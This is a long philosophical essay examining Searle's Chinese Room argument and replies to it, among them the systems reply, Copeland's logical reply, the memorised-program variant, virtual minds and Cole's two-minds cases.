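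Searle thinks that we understand English because we are organisms with a certain biological structure, which can cause perception, understanding and learning. In his view, anything else with a mind must have causal powers equal to the brain's, though he does not say that it must have neurons. Martians might have minds and be made of different stuff. Whether they do is an empirical question, like whether something chemically unlike chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. An artificial brain that duplicated the relevant causes would also duplicate the effects.

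Searle says a thinking machine must match the brain's causal powers, which he calls a trivial consequence of his view. He doesn't know which features of the brain produce minds, so "the causal powers of the brain" means little more than whatever in brains produces minds. A functionalist can accept that brains have these powers and attribute them to the brain's organisation, in which case anything organised the same way would have them too. To rule this out, Searle has to go back to the man in the room, who runs the program and reports no understanding. His doctrine of causal powers therefore depends on the thought experiment, so he can't use the doctrine to support it.

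His comparisons with other natural processes don't settle the matter either. Searle says nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk, or a simulated fire to burn down the neighborhood. That is because milk is a particular kind of physical substance and fire is a particular kind of physical process. But if a computer simulates a person working out that 7 times 8 is 56, it produces the actual answer, not an imitation of it. Searle would say that the computer has no idea that "56" means a number, but that reply relies on his claim about meaning, not on the comparison with milk. The two sides disagree about whether understanding is more like milk or more like multiplication.

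Searle also accuses strong AI of dualism, the view that the mind is something separate from the body. If only the program matters, he says, it could run on an electronic machine, a Cartesian soul or a "Hegelian world spirit". He grants that this isn't the traditional doctrine of two substances, but the charge is still exaggerated. A novel doesn't depend on any particular copy, but that doesn't mean it could survive the destruction of every copy and every memory of it. Harnad likewise says that the physical details of computational states are irrelevant, "except that there has to be some form of physical implementation".

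### Any hardware, but whose understanding?

Searle's choice of a person survives most of the complaints about what a person is made of. The remaining difficulty lies in the premise that the program "makes anything that runs it understand Chinese". Believers in strong AI might accept either of these claims:

- Whatever runs the program understands Chinese.
- Whenever something runs the program, something understands Chinese.

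The claim that whatever runs the program understands Chinese, and the weaker claim that running the program produces understanding, both apply equally to laptops, brains and men with rule books. The man's report that he doesn't understand Chinese directly conflicts with the first claim, but only if he is the thing running the program. It doesn't directly conflict with the weaker claim, which leaves open what does the understanding.

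Searle had some reason to attack the stronger claim, that the computer itself understands. He describes strong AI as the view that the programmed computer "really is a mind", and Schank's title credited the computer with understanding. The man's answer of "no" is damaging to this claim if its defender counts him as the computer. To answer someone who makes only the weaker claim, Searle must also show that nothing else in the room understands Chinese.

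## Whether the person's ignorance shows that nothing in the room understands

Nearly everyone accepts that the man in Searle's room doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concludes from this that running the program produces no understanding of Chinese at all, and critics object to this step perhaps more often than to any other. They say the man is only one of the things in the room that might understand Chinese.

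### The argument in three lines

With its conclusion added, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's two-premise version of the argument has three lines. Here C is a program for conversing fluently in Chinese, and a computing system is anything, human or not, that can run a program:

1. If strong AI is true, any computing system that runs C comes to understand Chinese by doing so.
2. I could run C and still not understand Chinese.
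3. So strong AI is false.

The conclusion follows if the "I" in the second line is one of the computing systems in the first, and by the encyclopedia's definition a man can be a computing system. But a programmed computer has several parts, and we still need to know which part, or which combination of parts, is supposed to understand, according to strong AI.

Believers in strong AI have done little to clarify this. Schank's group wavered between saying that the computer understands and saying that the program does. Searle's descriptions of strong AI vary too. In 1980 he wrote that the programmed computer understands, and in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of Books that the mind is "just a computer program". In Scientific American in 1990 he described thinking as the manipulation of symbols, which leaves open who or what is thinking. In *Searle's Chinese Box* (1997), the philosopher Larry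 Hauser accuses Searle of using "strong AI" equivocally, so that he seems to argue against the claim that computers can think while really arguing against something else. Hauser's complaint is broader than the one about parts and wholes, but the shifting descriptions make it harder to say whether strong AI is committed to the first line.

If "the system" means the processor, the man's report supports the second line well, because he does the processor's job and he is the one reporting. But strong AI doesn't imply that a processor will understand anything. Someone who thinks that a programmed computer understands stories need not think that its CPU does, just as someone who says that a car can carry five people does not think that its engine can.

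Now suppose the argument is about the whole system, meaning the operator, rule book, stored symbols and scratch paper taken together while the program runs. Strong AI does imply that this system will understand Chinese, because it corresponds to a programmed computer. But the second line then says that the system could run C without understanding Chinese, and the operator's report can't establish that, because he answers only about himself. If the system were asked in Chinese whether it understands and answered "yes", that would be no better evidence than a "yes" printed by a computer. So we have no useful testimony either way about whether the system understands.

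When Searle's paper first appeared, Marvin Minsky, and also Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested that running C may produce a mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system. Philosophers now call this the virtual mind reply. A games console can similarly produce a character with a personality that the console lacks. Such a mind doesn't run C but exists because something else does, so the first line must be weakened to say that whenever something runs C, something understands Chinese. The operator's report doesn't directly contradict that claim.

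| What "the system" means | Does strong AI say that it would understand Chinese? | Does the operator's report show that it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| The processor | No | Yes, if we trust him |
| The whole system | Yes | No, he reports only on himself |
| A mind that the running program produces | Yes, in some versions | No, he reports only on himself |

To refute strong AI, Searle must show that the same thing both runs the program and fails to understand. Critics charge that he seems to show this only because he changes the subject partway through the argument. Readers think of the whole programmed computer when they accept that it runs the program, but of the man alone when they accept that he doesn't understand.

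Searle could protest that he has changed nothing. According to strong AI, any system that runs the right program understands, and a man following rules is a system. But more than one thing can be said to "run" a program. Anna ran the odd-or-even program in the sense that she carried out its steps. Anna, the strip and the card also ran it, in the sense that together they contained everything the calculation needed. A believer in strong AI can say that only what contains the whole calculation could understand.

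### Copeland's diagnosis

The systems reply is the objection that the whole system may understand Chinese even though the operator does not. As Searle states it, the man is "merely part of a whole system, and the system does understand the story". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Ned Block, Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and Jerry Fodor among its many proponents.

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Searle's conclusion does not follow from his premise. The premise is that no amount of symbol-handling enables the operator, whom Copeland calls Joe Soap, to understand the Chinese he receives. The conclusion is that no amount of symbol-handling by Joe enables the system to understand it. Copeland compares this to inferring that a company has never sold pyjamas to Korea because Bill, one of its cleaners, has never done so.

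The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three-line version of Searle's argument is valid, while Copeland says that Searle's argument is invalid. These claims are compatible because validity here depends on whether the argument includes the assumption that the operator is the system. The argument is valid with that assumption, which is doubtful, and invalid without it. Searle's main way of supplying what is missing is to have the man memorise everything, so that the whole system is inside him.

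Copeland thinks only that Searle's argument fails to show that the system doesn't understand. He doesn't claim that the system does understand, and he thinks that Schank's program SAM, at least, does not. In a 2002 paper he called this objection the "logical reply" to distinguish it from the systems reply. His example there was a man called Clerk, who has no taxable assets in Japan although the organisation he belongs to may have some.

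Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but not yet Buried*, criticises both the parallel and the new name. He says that an organisation can have taxable assets because company law created it to act as a proxy for an individual, and that the room is nothing like this. But Copeland is only showing that a form of argument can lead from a true premise to a false conclusion. An example can show this whether or not its subject resembles the room.

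Damper's complaint about the name is fairer. He points out that we can read the systems reply as saying only that intelligence could reside in the whole system, which already includes Copeland's point. So people use "the systems reply" for two claims of very different strength. Copeland needs only the weaker one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the stronger one when he says that a system that appears to understand Chinese would have to understand it.

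### Neurons and the argument from part to whole

Some arguments from parts to wholes are good. If no part of a fence is metal, the fence isn't metal. Searle could therefore accept that this form of argument is unreliable in general but maintain that it works for understanding, because a whole can't understand if none of its parts do.

Paul and Patricia Churchland answer this well by pointing out that no single neuron understands English, yet people with brains full of neurons do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their 1990 reply to Searle imagines him as one of a great many agents working in parallel, each doing a small share of the processing. We should hardly expect such an agent to grasp what the messages mean. Searle's original operator isn't a close match for a neuron, but the argument requires only that a whole can understand something its parts do not, which is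 true of any brain.

Dennett and Hofstadter reprinted Searle's paper in their book *The Mind's I* with a commentary against it, and Searle reviewed the book. Dennett answered the review in The New York Review of Books, accusing Searle of arguing that the larger system doesn't understand Chinese because none of its subsystems does. Searle replied that this "is not and has never been my argument". He agrees that wholes have features their parts lack, and thinks mental states are such features, like the liquidity of water, which depends on how its molecules behave.

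Searle objects that neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the Chinese symbols. Both have syntax but no semantics, and adding paper to the man adds only more symbols and rules. Searle says that Dennett, Hofstadter and the other defenders of the systems reply haven't even begun to show how the larger system could get from syntax to semantics.

This is a better argument than the one Copeland attacks, but the man's ignorance has much less to do in it. Searle's 1990 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, needs just three claims:

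- Programs are purely formal.
- Minds have contents.
- Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.

This argument concludes that no program is enough for a mind, and it doesn't mention the room. But defenders of strong AI dispute its premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning, and the room is usually understood as support for that premise. If the room shows only that the man attaches no meaning to the symbols, it supports the premise only in the man's case. Searle then can't use the general premise to show that the rest of the room attaches no meaning to them either, unless he has some other reason to believe it.

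Searle is right that Dennett hasn't explained how a system of rules and paper could mean anything, but Searle hasn't explained how neurons do it either. He can say that we know from our own case that brains do it, and that we don't know this about the room. That is a good reason not to assume that the room understands Chinese, but it doesn't show that the room can't.

### People understand, and brains make it possible

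Boden's objection to the robot story was that people, rather than their brains, understand English, and that the brain is only the causal basis of this understanding. The objection also applies to the original room, where Searle again looks for understanding in something that only helps to bring it about. Boden called his error a category mistake, which means treating a thing as if it were the wrong kind of thing. In Gilbert Ryle's example, a visitor who has seen the colleges and libraries asks where the university is.

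Dennett had earlier said, similarly, that he understands English and his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as a man insisting that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett answered in The New York Review of Books that Searle had chosen his verb carefully, since a stomach digests pizza but doesn't eat or enjoy it. He called looking inside a person for the part that enjoys the pizza "a fool's errand".

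"Understand" seems closer to "enjoy" than to "digest", in that it describes a person rather than an organ. We can check whether a stomach on its own is digesting something by looking at what happens to the food. We check whether someone understands a story by what she does, such as how she answers questions and whether she laughs in the right places. But ordinary usage isn't a theory of the mind, and Searle can stipulate that brains understand.

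Whether brains understand or only people do makes little difference to the argument about the room. If brains understand, we should compare the Beijing woman's brain with the whole system, since the room's rules for Chinese are on paper rather than in the operator's head. If only people understand, we should ask whether the running program produces a person who understands Chinese. Asking the operator whether he understands Chinese is not enough on either view, even though he is a person.

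If Boden is right that understanding belongs to people, there is also reason to doubt the claim by some of Searle's critics that the whole system understands Chinese. A man with a rule book and several baskets isn't a person, or at least isn't a second person besides the man. The virtual mind reply fits her view better, since it allows the system to be the causal basis of a mind without being the mind.

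### A person and bits of paper

Searle said he felt "somewhat embarrassed" to answer the systems reply at all. He described it as the idea that a person doesn't understand Chinese but "somehow the conjunction of that person and bits of paper might". He thought only someone "in the grip of an ideology" would find this plausible.

It does sound odd to say that the conjunction of a man and bits of paper understands Chinese. Much of the oddness comes from the word "conjunction", which suggests that the man and the paper are merely in the same place. If he stopped working, they would still be in the same place, but they would answer no questions. People who make the systems reply mean the man and the paper while he is running the program, when what he writes on one sheet determines which rule he looks up next.

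A person with paper can also do things that the person can't do alone. Most of us can't multiply two twenty-digit numbers in our heads, but we can with pencil and paper. Searle might rightly answer that this is only an ability, not understanding. But the example still means that we can't dismiss the paper just because it is paper.

Dennett complained in The New York Review of Books that Searle's wording makes the program sound small, and suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff. His complaint was weakened because he and Hofstadter had misquoted Searle five times as writing "a few slips of paper". Searle replied that the program he described would fill an enormous number of bits of paper, and that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the neurophysiological powers of the man's brain. Dennett answered that nobody says it would. The claim is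 that the larger system has powers of its own.

I think Searle is right that size alone proves nothing, and Dennett is right about where to look for the powers. Searle's remark about the man's brain is an answer only if understanding has to be in the man's brain.

The philosopher David Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious and knows exactly what it is doing, such as receiving chemicals, firing, and squirting chemicals at its neighbours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole thinks that these neurons would find it implausible that their joint activity produced a mind that understands English. They would be wrong, because Cole does understand English. Searle asks us to imagine being the operator, so perhaps we find the systems reply implausible for the same reason that the neurons would doubt Cole's understanding. This suggests that we should not put much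 weight on our intuition about the room, although an intuition formed from inside can still be right.

### Who is assuming what

Searle says that the systems reply "begs the question by insisting without argument that the system must understand Chinese", meaning that it assumes what it needs to prove. The charge is fair against Kurzweil. He thinks that a system that behaves as if it understands must understand, which is the claim Searle's example is meant to refute. Copeland agrees that the reply begs the question in this form.

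It is unfair to someone who claims only that the inference from Joe to the system fails. If I search the kitchen for the cat and conclude that it has left the house, you can point out that I haven't looked upstairs. You don't have to know where the cat is, or even believe that there is a cat. In the same way, Copeland can reject the inference without taking a view on whether the system understands.

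Searle next asks what reason there could be to suppose that anything in the room understands. The only grounds he can find are that the inputs and outputs match a native speaker's and that a program connects them. He thinks his example shows that these aren't enough, because two systems could both pass the Turing test when only one of them understands. On his account, the English-speaking man is the one that understands, and whatever is handling the Chinese is the one that doesn't. But the two sides disagree about whether the Chinese system understands, so Searle is assuming what he should prove.

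Searle is still right to ask for a reason to think the system understands. Strong AI is a positive claim, so its supporters need evidence for it, and blocking his argument doesn't provide any. If he had said only that nobody has given us a good reason to think the system understands, the systems reply would have been little use against him. But in 1990 he wrote in Scientific American that strong AI admits of "a simple and decisive refutation", and a lack of evidence for a view doesn't refute it.

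### The stomach objection

Searle also argues that the systems reply would attribute minds to far too many things. At some level of description, he says, his stomach processes information and runs any number of computer programs. If the system in the room understands because it has a certain sort of input and output with a program in between, he argues, we have no principled way to deny that stomachs, hearts and livers understand too.

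Searle anticipates the objection that Chinese sentences carry information and food doesn't. He replies that neither carries information from his point of view in the room, since the Chinese is just meaningless squiggles to him. The information exists only for the programmers and the people who read the answers, and they could also treat what goes into and comes out of his digestive organs as information if they wished.

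This comparison has two problems. Strong AI is the claim that the right program is enough for understanding, not that any program is. A stomach digests hamburgers but can't answer questions about them, and nobody has suggested that it runs a program that could. Searle also appeals to what the Chinese is like from his own point of view, but that is still the operator's point of view, so someone who accepts the systems reply has no reason to accept the comparison.

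If we read the stomach's activity as Chinese conversation, the reading would soon stop making sense unless we kept changing it. McCarthy raised the same difficulty about reading stock market predictions into Chinese text. If we may change the reading as often as we like, then a stomach can run any program, including the one for Chinese, but so can a brick. The fault then lies in such a loose idea of running a program, not in the claim that whole systems can understand.

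Searle's argument is stronger when he says that a theory of the mind must distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, and that the difference must lie in the things themselves, not in how we describe them. He quotes McCarthy as writing in 1979 that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". Searle thinks that the study of the mind starts from facts like people having beliefs and thermostats not having them, so a theory that implies otherwise is false. He asks us to think hard for one minute about what it would take for "that hunk of metal on the wall" to have beliefs that could be nervous, dogmatic or superstitious.

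A person can accept all of this about thermostats and still consistently think that the room understands Chinese, on the grounds that a thermostat's program is much too simple. But this person has to explain which programs are the right ones. They could say that the right programs are those that make a thing behave as if it understands. That excludes the stomach, but it is also very close to the Turing test, which Searle rejects. So the objection doesn't refute the systems reply, but it does show that people who believe the bolder version of that reply have more to explain.

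### Shaffer and Nute on what is possible

Michael Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, agrees with Searle that the usual systems reply begs the question, but thinks Searle's argument fails anyway. He describes the situation in the room in six statements, from "The room occupant knows no Chinese" to the statement that the occupant's handling of the symbols is indistinguishable from a competent speaker's. Searle then needs two more premises, that the six statements are possible together and that, if they are, syntax isn't sufficient for mental content.

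Shaffer divides this last premise into two steps. The first is that if the situation is possible, the occupant lacks the mental states of a native speaker. The second, which he calls SM, is that if the occupant lacks those states, syntax isn't sufficient for mental content. Since the story already says that the occupant knows no Chinese, the premise depends almost entirely on SM. SM draws a general conclusion about syntax from one person's ignorance, and Shaffer says that Searle gives no substantive argument for it.

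Critics might reply that the occupant does understand Chinese, or that the room does even though he doesn't. Shaffer thinks both replies simply assert what strong AI has to prove. He suggests imagining a world almost exactly like ours, but with a law of nature by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of syntax. An occupant there would understand Chinese if his rules were rich enough, but would understand nothing if they were poor. Shaffer says that nothing in Searle's story excludes such a law, and that this world may be the actual one. He thinks a functionalist only needs to claim that it is possible for syntax to be sufficient for meaning.

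Donald Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misread how strong Searle's premise is. Shuyi Feng (冯, 2020) explains Nute's point in detail in *模态版中文屋论证研究*, a study of the dispute. "Syntax is not sufficient for semantics" means only that there is at least one possible case of syntax without semantics. Similarly, one rainy day without a flood proves that rain is not sufficient for a flood, however many floods there have been on other days. So Searle can allow that meaning emerges in Shaffer's world, as long as it fails to emerge in some other world.

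Feng agrees with Nute about what the premise means, but denies that this is enough to save the argument, because Nute gives no separate reason to think the premise is true. Shaffer also has a problem, because to contradict Searle he would have to say that it is possible for syntax to be *necessarily* accompanied by semantics. In the modal logic S5, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary. If Shaffer could establish the possibility, he would therefore have won the whole argument, so he can't assume it without argument.

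Shaffer says there is nothing contradictory about meaning emerging from syntax. Feng answers with Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Nobody has found a contradiction in the conjecture or in its denial, but one of them must be impossible. So the failure to find a contradiction is poor evidence that something is possible. Feng concludes that neither Shaffer nor Nute has settled whether the argument has a gap.

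That seems right if "sufficient" means sufficient in every possible world. But believers in strong AI may mean only that running the right program produces understanding under the actual laws of nature. An imaginary world where the program runs and nobody understands wouldn't refute that claim, just as an imaginary world where striking a dry match never lights it doesn't show that matches won't light in ours. Shaffer's remark that his world may be ours is more useful on this reading, since Searle would then have to show what would happen in a real room, not just a possible one.

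Even on Nute's reading, Searle needs a possible case in which the program runs and nothing understands Chinese, but his story only provides one in which the occupant doesn't understand it. Feng says in a note that asking whether the occupant understands Chinese is really asking whether there is any semantics in the world Searle imagines. Defenders of the systems reply deny that these are the same question, and neither Shaffer's possible world nor Nute's correction gives a reason to think they are.

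## Whether memorising the program leaves one mind or two

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules in the ledger and the Chinese symbols in the data banks, and does all the calculations in his head. The man no longer needs the room and could work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, "because there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him".

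Nobody could really memorise the program. At one rule a minute, without sleep, a person would need about 190 years to learn a hundred million rules. Searle claims only that memorising it is possible in principle, which is enough for a thought experiment. But the man would need a memory quite unlike ours, so we are guessing when we suppose he would say he doesn't understand Chinese.

Having the man memorise the program answers the complaint that Searle had questioned only one part of the system. His opponents can't say that memorising the rules destroyed the understanding, because the man goes through the same steps in the same order, and believers in strong AI hold that it makes no difference whether a rule is in ink or in neurons. So if the man and his papers understood Chinese before he memorised the papers, there must be an understanding of Chinese somewhere inside him afterwards, even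 though he sincerely says that he doesn't understand a word.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares Searle's idea of memorising the program with later work on the "extended mind". In an example from Andy Clark and David Chalmers, a man called Otto has lost much of his memory and keeps information in notebooks instead. If Otto can regain an ability by storing information outside his head, then Searle should gain any ability the room had by memorising its information. He still doesn't understand Chinese, so apparently the room didn't either.

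This argument is weak because moving information into someone's head doesn't always make it available to him. A courier who memorises a coded letter character by character has the whole message in his head but can't tell you what it means. Otto's notebook helps him because he can read an address in it and go there, whereas the operator never uses the rules to find out anything about hamburgers. Searle might reply that the courier's letter means something only because somebody else can decode it. That may be right, but the courier's ignorance doesn't show it.

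### What the operator becomes

Suppose Anna learns her four rules by heart, looks once at a strip with three strokes, and puts everything away. She pictures the strip, keeps the letter and her place in mind, and after a few moments says "triangle". The program and the memory are now inside her, along with the processor. (With only four rules a real Anna would soon guess what the triangle meant, so we have to suppose that she isn't curious.)

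Before Anna memorised the program, Ben could take over in the middle of a run by sitting down at the desk. Now she has to tell him the rules, the strip, the letter and her place, but nothing else. He doesn't need her opinions or her memories of school, because the calculation never used them. The calculation happens inside Anna but depends on very little of what makes her the person she is.

So after memorising the program, the operator still carries out the same rules, but he fetches them from memory instead of from the book. "The computer is me" is closer to the truth than it was in the room, because he now holds the program and the data as well as doing the processor's work. But when we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese, he still answers from what he knows as an English speaker, not by following the rules.

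Containing the system is also different from being the system. The man existed before he learned the rules, and he could forget them all and go on living. Neither is true of the system, so the two can't be identical, because identical things share all their properties. Searle doesn't quite say that they are identical, only that the system "is just a part of him".

If the man were the system, his failure to understand Chinese would be the system's failure. But if the system is only a part of him, Searle needs a further reason to think that this part can't understand Chinese either.

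### Copeland on persons and their parts

Copeland spells out the premise missing from Searle's argument about the memorised program. This premise, which he calls the Part-Of principle, is that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. Adding it makes the argument valid, but Searle gives no reason to believe it. The principle is plainly false as a general claim, since your hand can fit through a letterbox and you can't. Searle needs it to be true of mental abilities.

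According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland argued in a 2002 paper that something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese although Searle does not, just as modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that let us catch cricket balls. Few people who can catch a ball know what a tensor is. The example is open to doubt, because the brain may only behave as if it were solving equations, just as a thrown ball follows a curve without calculating it.

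His earlier paper on the Chinese gym has a better example. AI researchers kidnap a man, X, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, which they have wired to a keyboard and a screen, without harming his abilities. The program proves theorems of tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. X sees the formulas on the screen, but they mean nothing to him. So a part of X can prove theorems that X can't.

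Searle might reply that X can prove the theorems after all, because a part of him does. Copeland points out that Searle would then have to dismiss X's own statement that he can't do the proofs. By the same reasoning, Searle would have to dismiss the statement of the man who has memorised the Chinese program that he doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle's argument depends on that statement.

A more promising defence is to restrict the principle to understanding. A machine might prove theorems without understanding them, so X's cortex may understand no more than the room does. Copeland doubts that any such restriction will work. He thinks the principle fails whenever part of a person has an ability and that part's output goes straight to the outside world, and he imagines the kidnappers getting X's liver to work like a brain.

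The liver is a difficult case for Searle because he holds that anything with causal powers equal to the brain's would have a mind. Suppose that X's liver had such powers and conversed in Chinese, by wire, while X understood none. Searle would have to agree that there was an understanding of Chinese inside X that X lacked. He might reply that the liver was no longer really part of X but had become somebody else living in X's body. That sounds sensible, but if he says it, he can't assume that the memorised program is part of the man in the sense he needs.

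A liver with the powers of a brain is very different from a set of remembered rules, and Searle can insist on the difference. But he would then be relying on his view of what brains can do and programs can't, rather than on the fact that the system is inside the man.

### Two persons in one head

If the memorised program produces understanding and the man doesn't have it, somebody else must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole (1984) and Ned Block (1998) both thought that the man wouldn't become the system by memorising it, and that the result would be more like multiple personality, with two persons in one head. One would speak only English and the other only Chinese. The Chinese speaker would give the answers, and the English speaker wouldn't understand them.

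John Haugeland made a related criticism in 2002. Searle asks what it would be like for him to consciously carry out the operations that, according to the theory, are enough to implement another mind. Haugeland replied that implementing a mind isn't the same as having it, so Searle's experience of carrying them out is irrelevant.

A modern laptop can run a program that imitates a home computer from the early 1980s. The imitated machine has 48 kilobytes of memory and soon runs out, even though the laptop has hundreds of thousands of times as much and most of it is free. This shows that we can't in general infer the features of what a machine implements from the features of the machine itself, though it doesn't show that minds are like computer memory.

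Tim Maudlin reached a similar conclusion in a 1989 paper on whether a machine made of water buckets could be conscious if it ran the right program. He thought it could not, and his main target was the computational theory of consciousness. But he wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or separate minds existing at the same time. His agreement with Searle's critics is notable because he had no wish to defend the theory Searle was attacking.

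In his 1996 discussion, Chalmers calls the operator a "demon" and treats it as only a helper, so we can't infer anything about the experiences of the system as a whole from the demon's own. He suggests that we could think of the room as "two mental systems realized within the same physical space". The organisation of the demon's brain gives rise to the demon's experiences, and the quite different organisation of the rules and stored symbols gives rise to the Chinese ones. Memorising the program puts both inside one skull but doesn't mix them, much as Anna's letter P stayed separate from her memories of school.

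*Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992) is a long electronic argument about the memorised version. In it, the computer scientist Donald Perlis compared the two minds to levels in a computer, where programs in one language run by means of programs in a simpler one. On his account, Searle's brain produces Searle's mind, which produces a second mind by following the rules. Perlis called this second mind Virtual Jah-Sur. He thought Searle would know that he was following instructions to make odd noises with his mouth, but only Virtual Jah-Sur would know that the noises were Mandarin words, and it would be unaware of the effort behind each sound.

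Perlis's picture differs from multiple personality, where rival personalities are supposed to compete for a body and one can take over when another withdraws. In Perlis's picture, the two minds don't compete, because the lower mind produces the higher one. If Searle falls asleep, Virtual Jah-Sur stops too.

### Breakfast, and a speaker of Korean

In papers from 1991 and 1994, Cole tried to show that any mind the program produced would have to be distinct from the operator's. He began by noting that descriptions of the room usually include little of the conversation. Schank's programs answered a few questions about what other people did in a restaurant. But Searle means his conclusion to cover every program, including one that could pass the hardest Turing test, and unrestricted conversation includes questions about the speaker, such as "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did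 you have for breakfast?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these examples, along with a question about the speaker's attitude toward Mao.

Suppose the operator had toast for breakfast, and the programmers based their data on a woman in Beijing who has rice porridge. Somebody asks him in Chinese what he had for breakfast. He follows the rules and writes the characters for rice porridge. His answer would have been different if the programmers had changed the breakfast entry in the data, but not if he had eaten eggs. His height, address and politics don't affect the answers either. In Cole's view, the only thing of his own that the operator contributes to the answers is his industriousness.

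Memorising the program makes no difference. The entry about porridge is then in the man's head, but he doesn't believe that he had porridge, or even know that the entry is about breakfast. So if the answers express anyone's beliefs, those beliefs aren't his.

Cole's other case has a single program that takes questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers display one set of memories and opinions and the Korean answers display another. Asked in Chinese whether she knows Korean, the Chinese speaker says that she doesn't, and the Korean speaker likewise denies knowing Chinese. Cole's reasoning then goes roughly like this:

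1. Whoever understands the Chinese questions knows no Korean.
2. Whoever understands the Korean questions knows Korean.
3. So they are two different minds.
4. One thing can't be identical with two different things, so neither the operator nor the whole system can be both of them.

The system could still be one of the two speakers, but there is no reason to pick the Chinese speaker over the Korean one, and Cole concluded that it is neither. This is where his view departs from the systems reply. Anyone who says that the whole system understands must either say that it both knows and doesn't know Korean, or admit that "the system understands" was a loose way of talking about something the system produces.

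The first step is the weak one, because our only evidence that the Chinese speaker knows no Korean is that the program prints a denial. A spy who speaks both languages can deny in each that he knows the other. Even without deceit, the program might have one mind that plays two parts, with rules against mentioning in one language what it has said in the other. There is a good case for separate stores of information, but it is harder to be sure that there would be separate minds.

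Both cases have a more basic limit, which is that distinct characters need not have minds. Sherlock Holmes plays the violin and Dr Watson doesn't, so they are two characters, and neither is Arthur Conan Doyle, but it doesn't follow that Holmes ever had a thought. A person's answers about porridge can likewise belong to a character. Video games and language models also produce characters, and this doesn't settle whether there is a mind behind any of them.

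Cole's conclusion allows for this because it is conditional. He argued that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the operator is not the one who understands. Searle needs a different conditional, that if running the program creates an understanding of Chinese, the operator has it. The operator's "no" can refute strong AI only if Searle's conditional is true. The test cases are good evidence for Cole's conditional, whether or not any program has ever understood anything.

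Arithmetic may help show how much depends on this. Suppose you give strong AI a 20 per cent chance of being right about the memorised program, and the operator then tells you that he understands no Chinese.

| How likely you think it is that any understanding would be the operator's | Chance that the program produces understanding, after he says "no" |
|---|---|
| Certain, as Searle's argument requires | 0 per cent |
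| Fifty-fifty | About 11 per cent |
| Ruled out, as Cole argues | 20 per cent |

In the last row, the operator would say "no" whether or not the program produced understanding, so his answer can't change your mind. The 20 per cent figure is arbitrary. Someone who started at 1 per cent could agree with everything Cole said and stay at 1 per cent.

### One subsystem inside another

In his 1980 paper, Searle had already considered the idea that the man contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He thought they were "not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows what a hamburger is and that the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle to write after which. He says the Chinese subsystem is just the part of the English subsystem that shuffles meaningless symbols according to rules in English.

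The remark about squiggles describes what the operator knows. People who believe in the second mind don't think it knows anything about squiggles. A woman in Beijing doesn't think of Chinese words as squiggles, and she couldn't tell you which of her neurons fire when she reads them. On this view the second mind would be in her position, thinking about restaurants and unaware of the rule-following that makes its thoughts possible. Searle may be right that no such mind exists, but he hasn't given a reason here, because he has only attributed the operator's experience to the other subsystem.

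His claim that the Chinese subsystem is part of the English one is stronger, since the man couldn't follow the rules without understanding English. But if programmers translated the rules into German and gave them to a German speaker, the Chinese answers would stay the same. The English is needed only to get this particular man to carry out the steps. That dependence doesn't make the Chinese subsystem part of the English one, just as a patient who depends on a heart-lung machine isn't part of the technician who runs it.

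Searle's point about hamburgers is stronger. Outdoors, the man may have a real hamburger in front of him, which he can see and smell, and he can say in English that it is overcooked. If someone passes him a note in Chinese asking what is on his plate, the rules for the original conversation can't give him the answer, because they take no input from his eyes. So the second mind would be unable to see, even though the man's eyes work. This is a reason to doubt that its word for "hamburger" means what ours does. But the doubt comes from the missing connection to his eyes, and it would be just as strong if the man were fluent in Chinese.

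### Harnad, Perlis and the unreliable witness

In the 1992 debate that Hayes and colleagues published, Harnad took Searle's side. He asked whether Searle would understand Chinese if he ran the program himself, and whether anyone or anything else in Searle would understand it. He answered "no" to both questions. Perlis agreed that Searle would not understand Chinese, but he answered "Yes!" to the second question, since the computational theory implies that there would be a mind at the higher level. He complained that Searle had given no argument for answering "no" to that question.

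Harnad didn't claim to have a proof. He listed several possibilities that he couldn't exclude:

- Searle might come to understand Chinese consciously.
- A second conscious mind might arise in him, to which he had no access.
- Understanding might go on in him without being in anybody's mind.

But we can't prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either, and Harnad thought it reasonable to dismiss both ideas as implausible. In his view, multiple personality usually has causes such as childhood abuse, and we have no reason to think that memorising rules for symbols would produce it.

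He is surely right about the psychiatry. But nobody has ever memorised a program like this, so there are no cases to judge by. The comparison is also a stronger objection to Cole and Block than to Perlis, because the second mind Perlis describes isn't split off from the first.

Perlis gave a simpler answer: the "implausible conclusion" is just what the theory claims. Computationalists have always held that mindless work at a low level can add up to a mind at a higher one. Searle put himself at the low level and found no understanding of Chinese there, as they would have predicted. Perlis compared him with someone who follows rules for moving patches of light on a screen and, without knowing it, plays brilliant chess. Harnad denied that any chess would be played, because chess needs a player and there is "nobody home". He added that the difference between levels was irrelevant, since a man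 given the ordinary rules of chess in an unfamiliar code would be just as ignorant of what he was doing.

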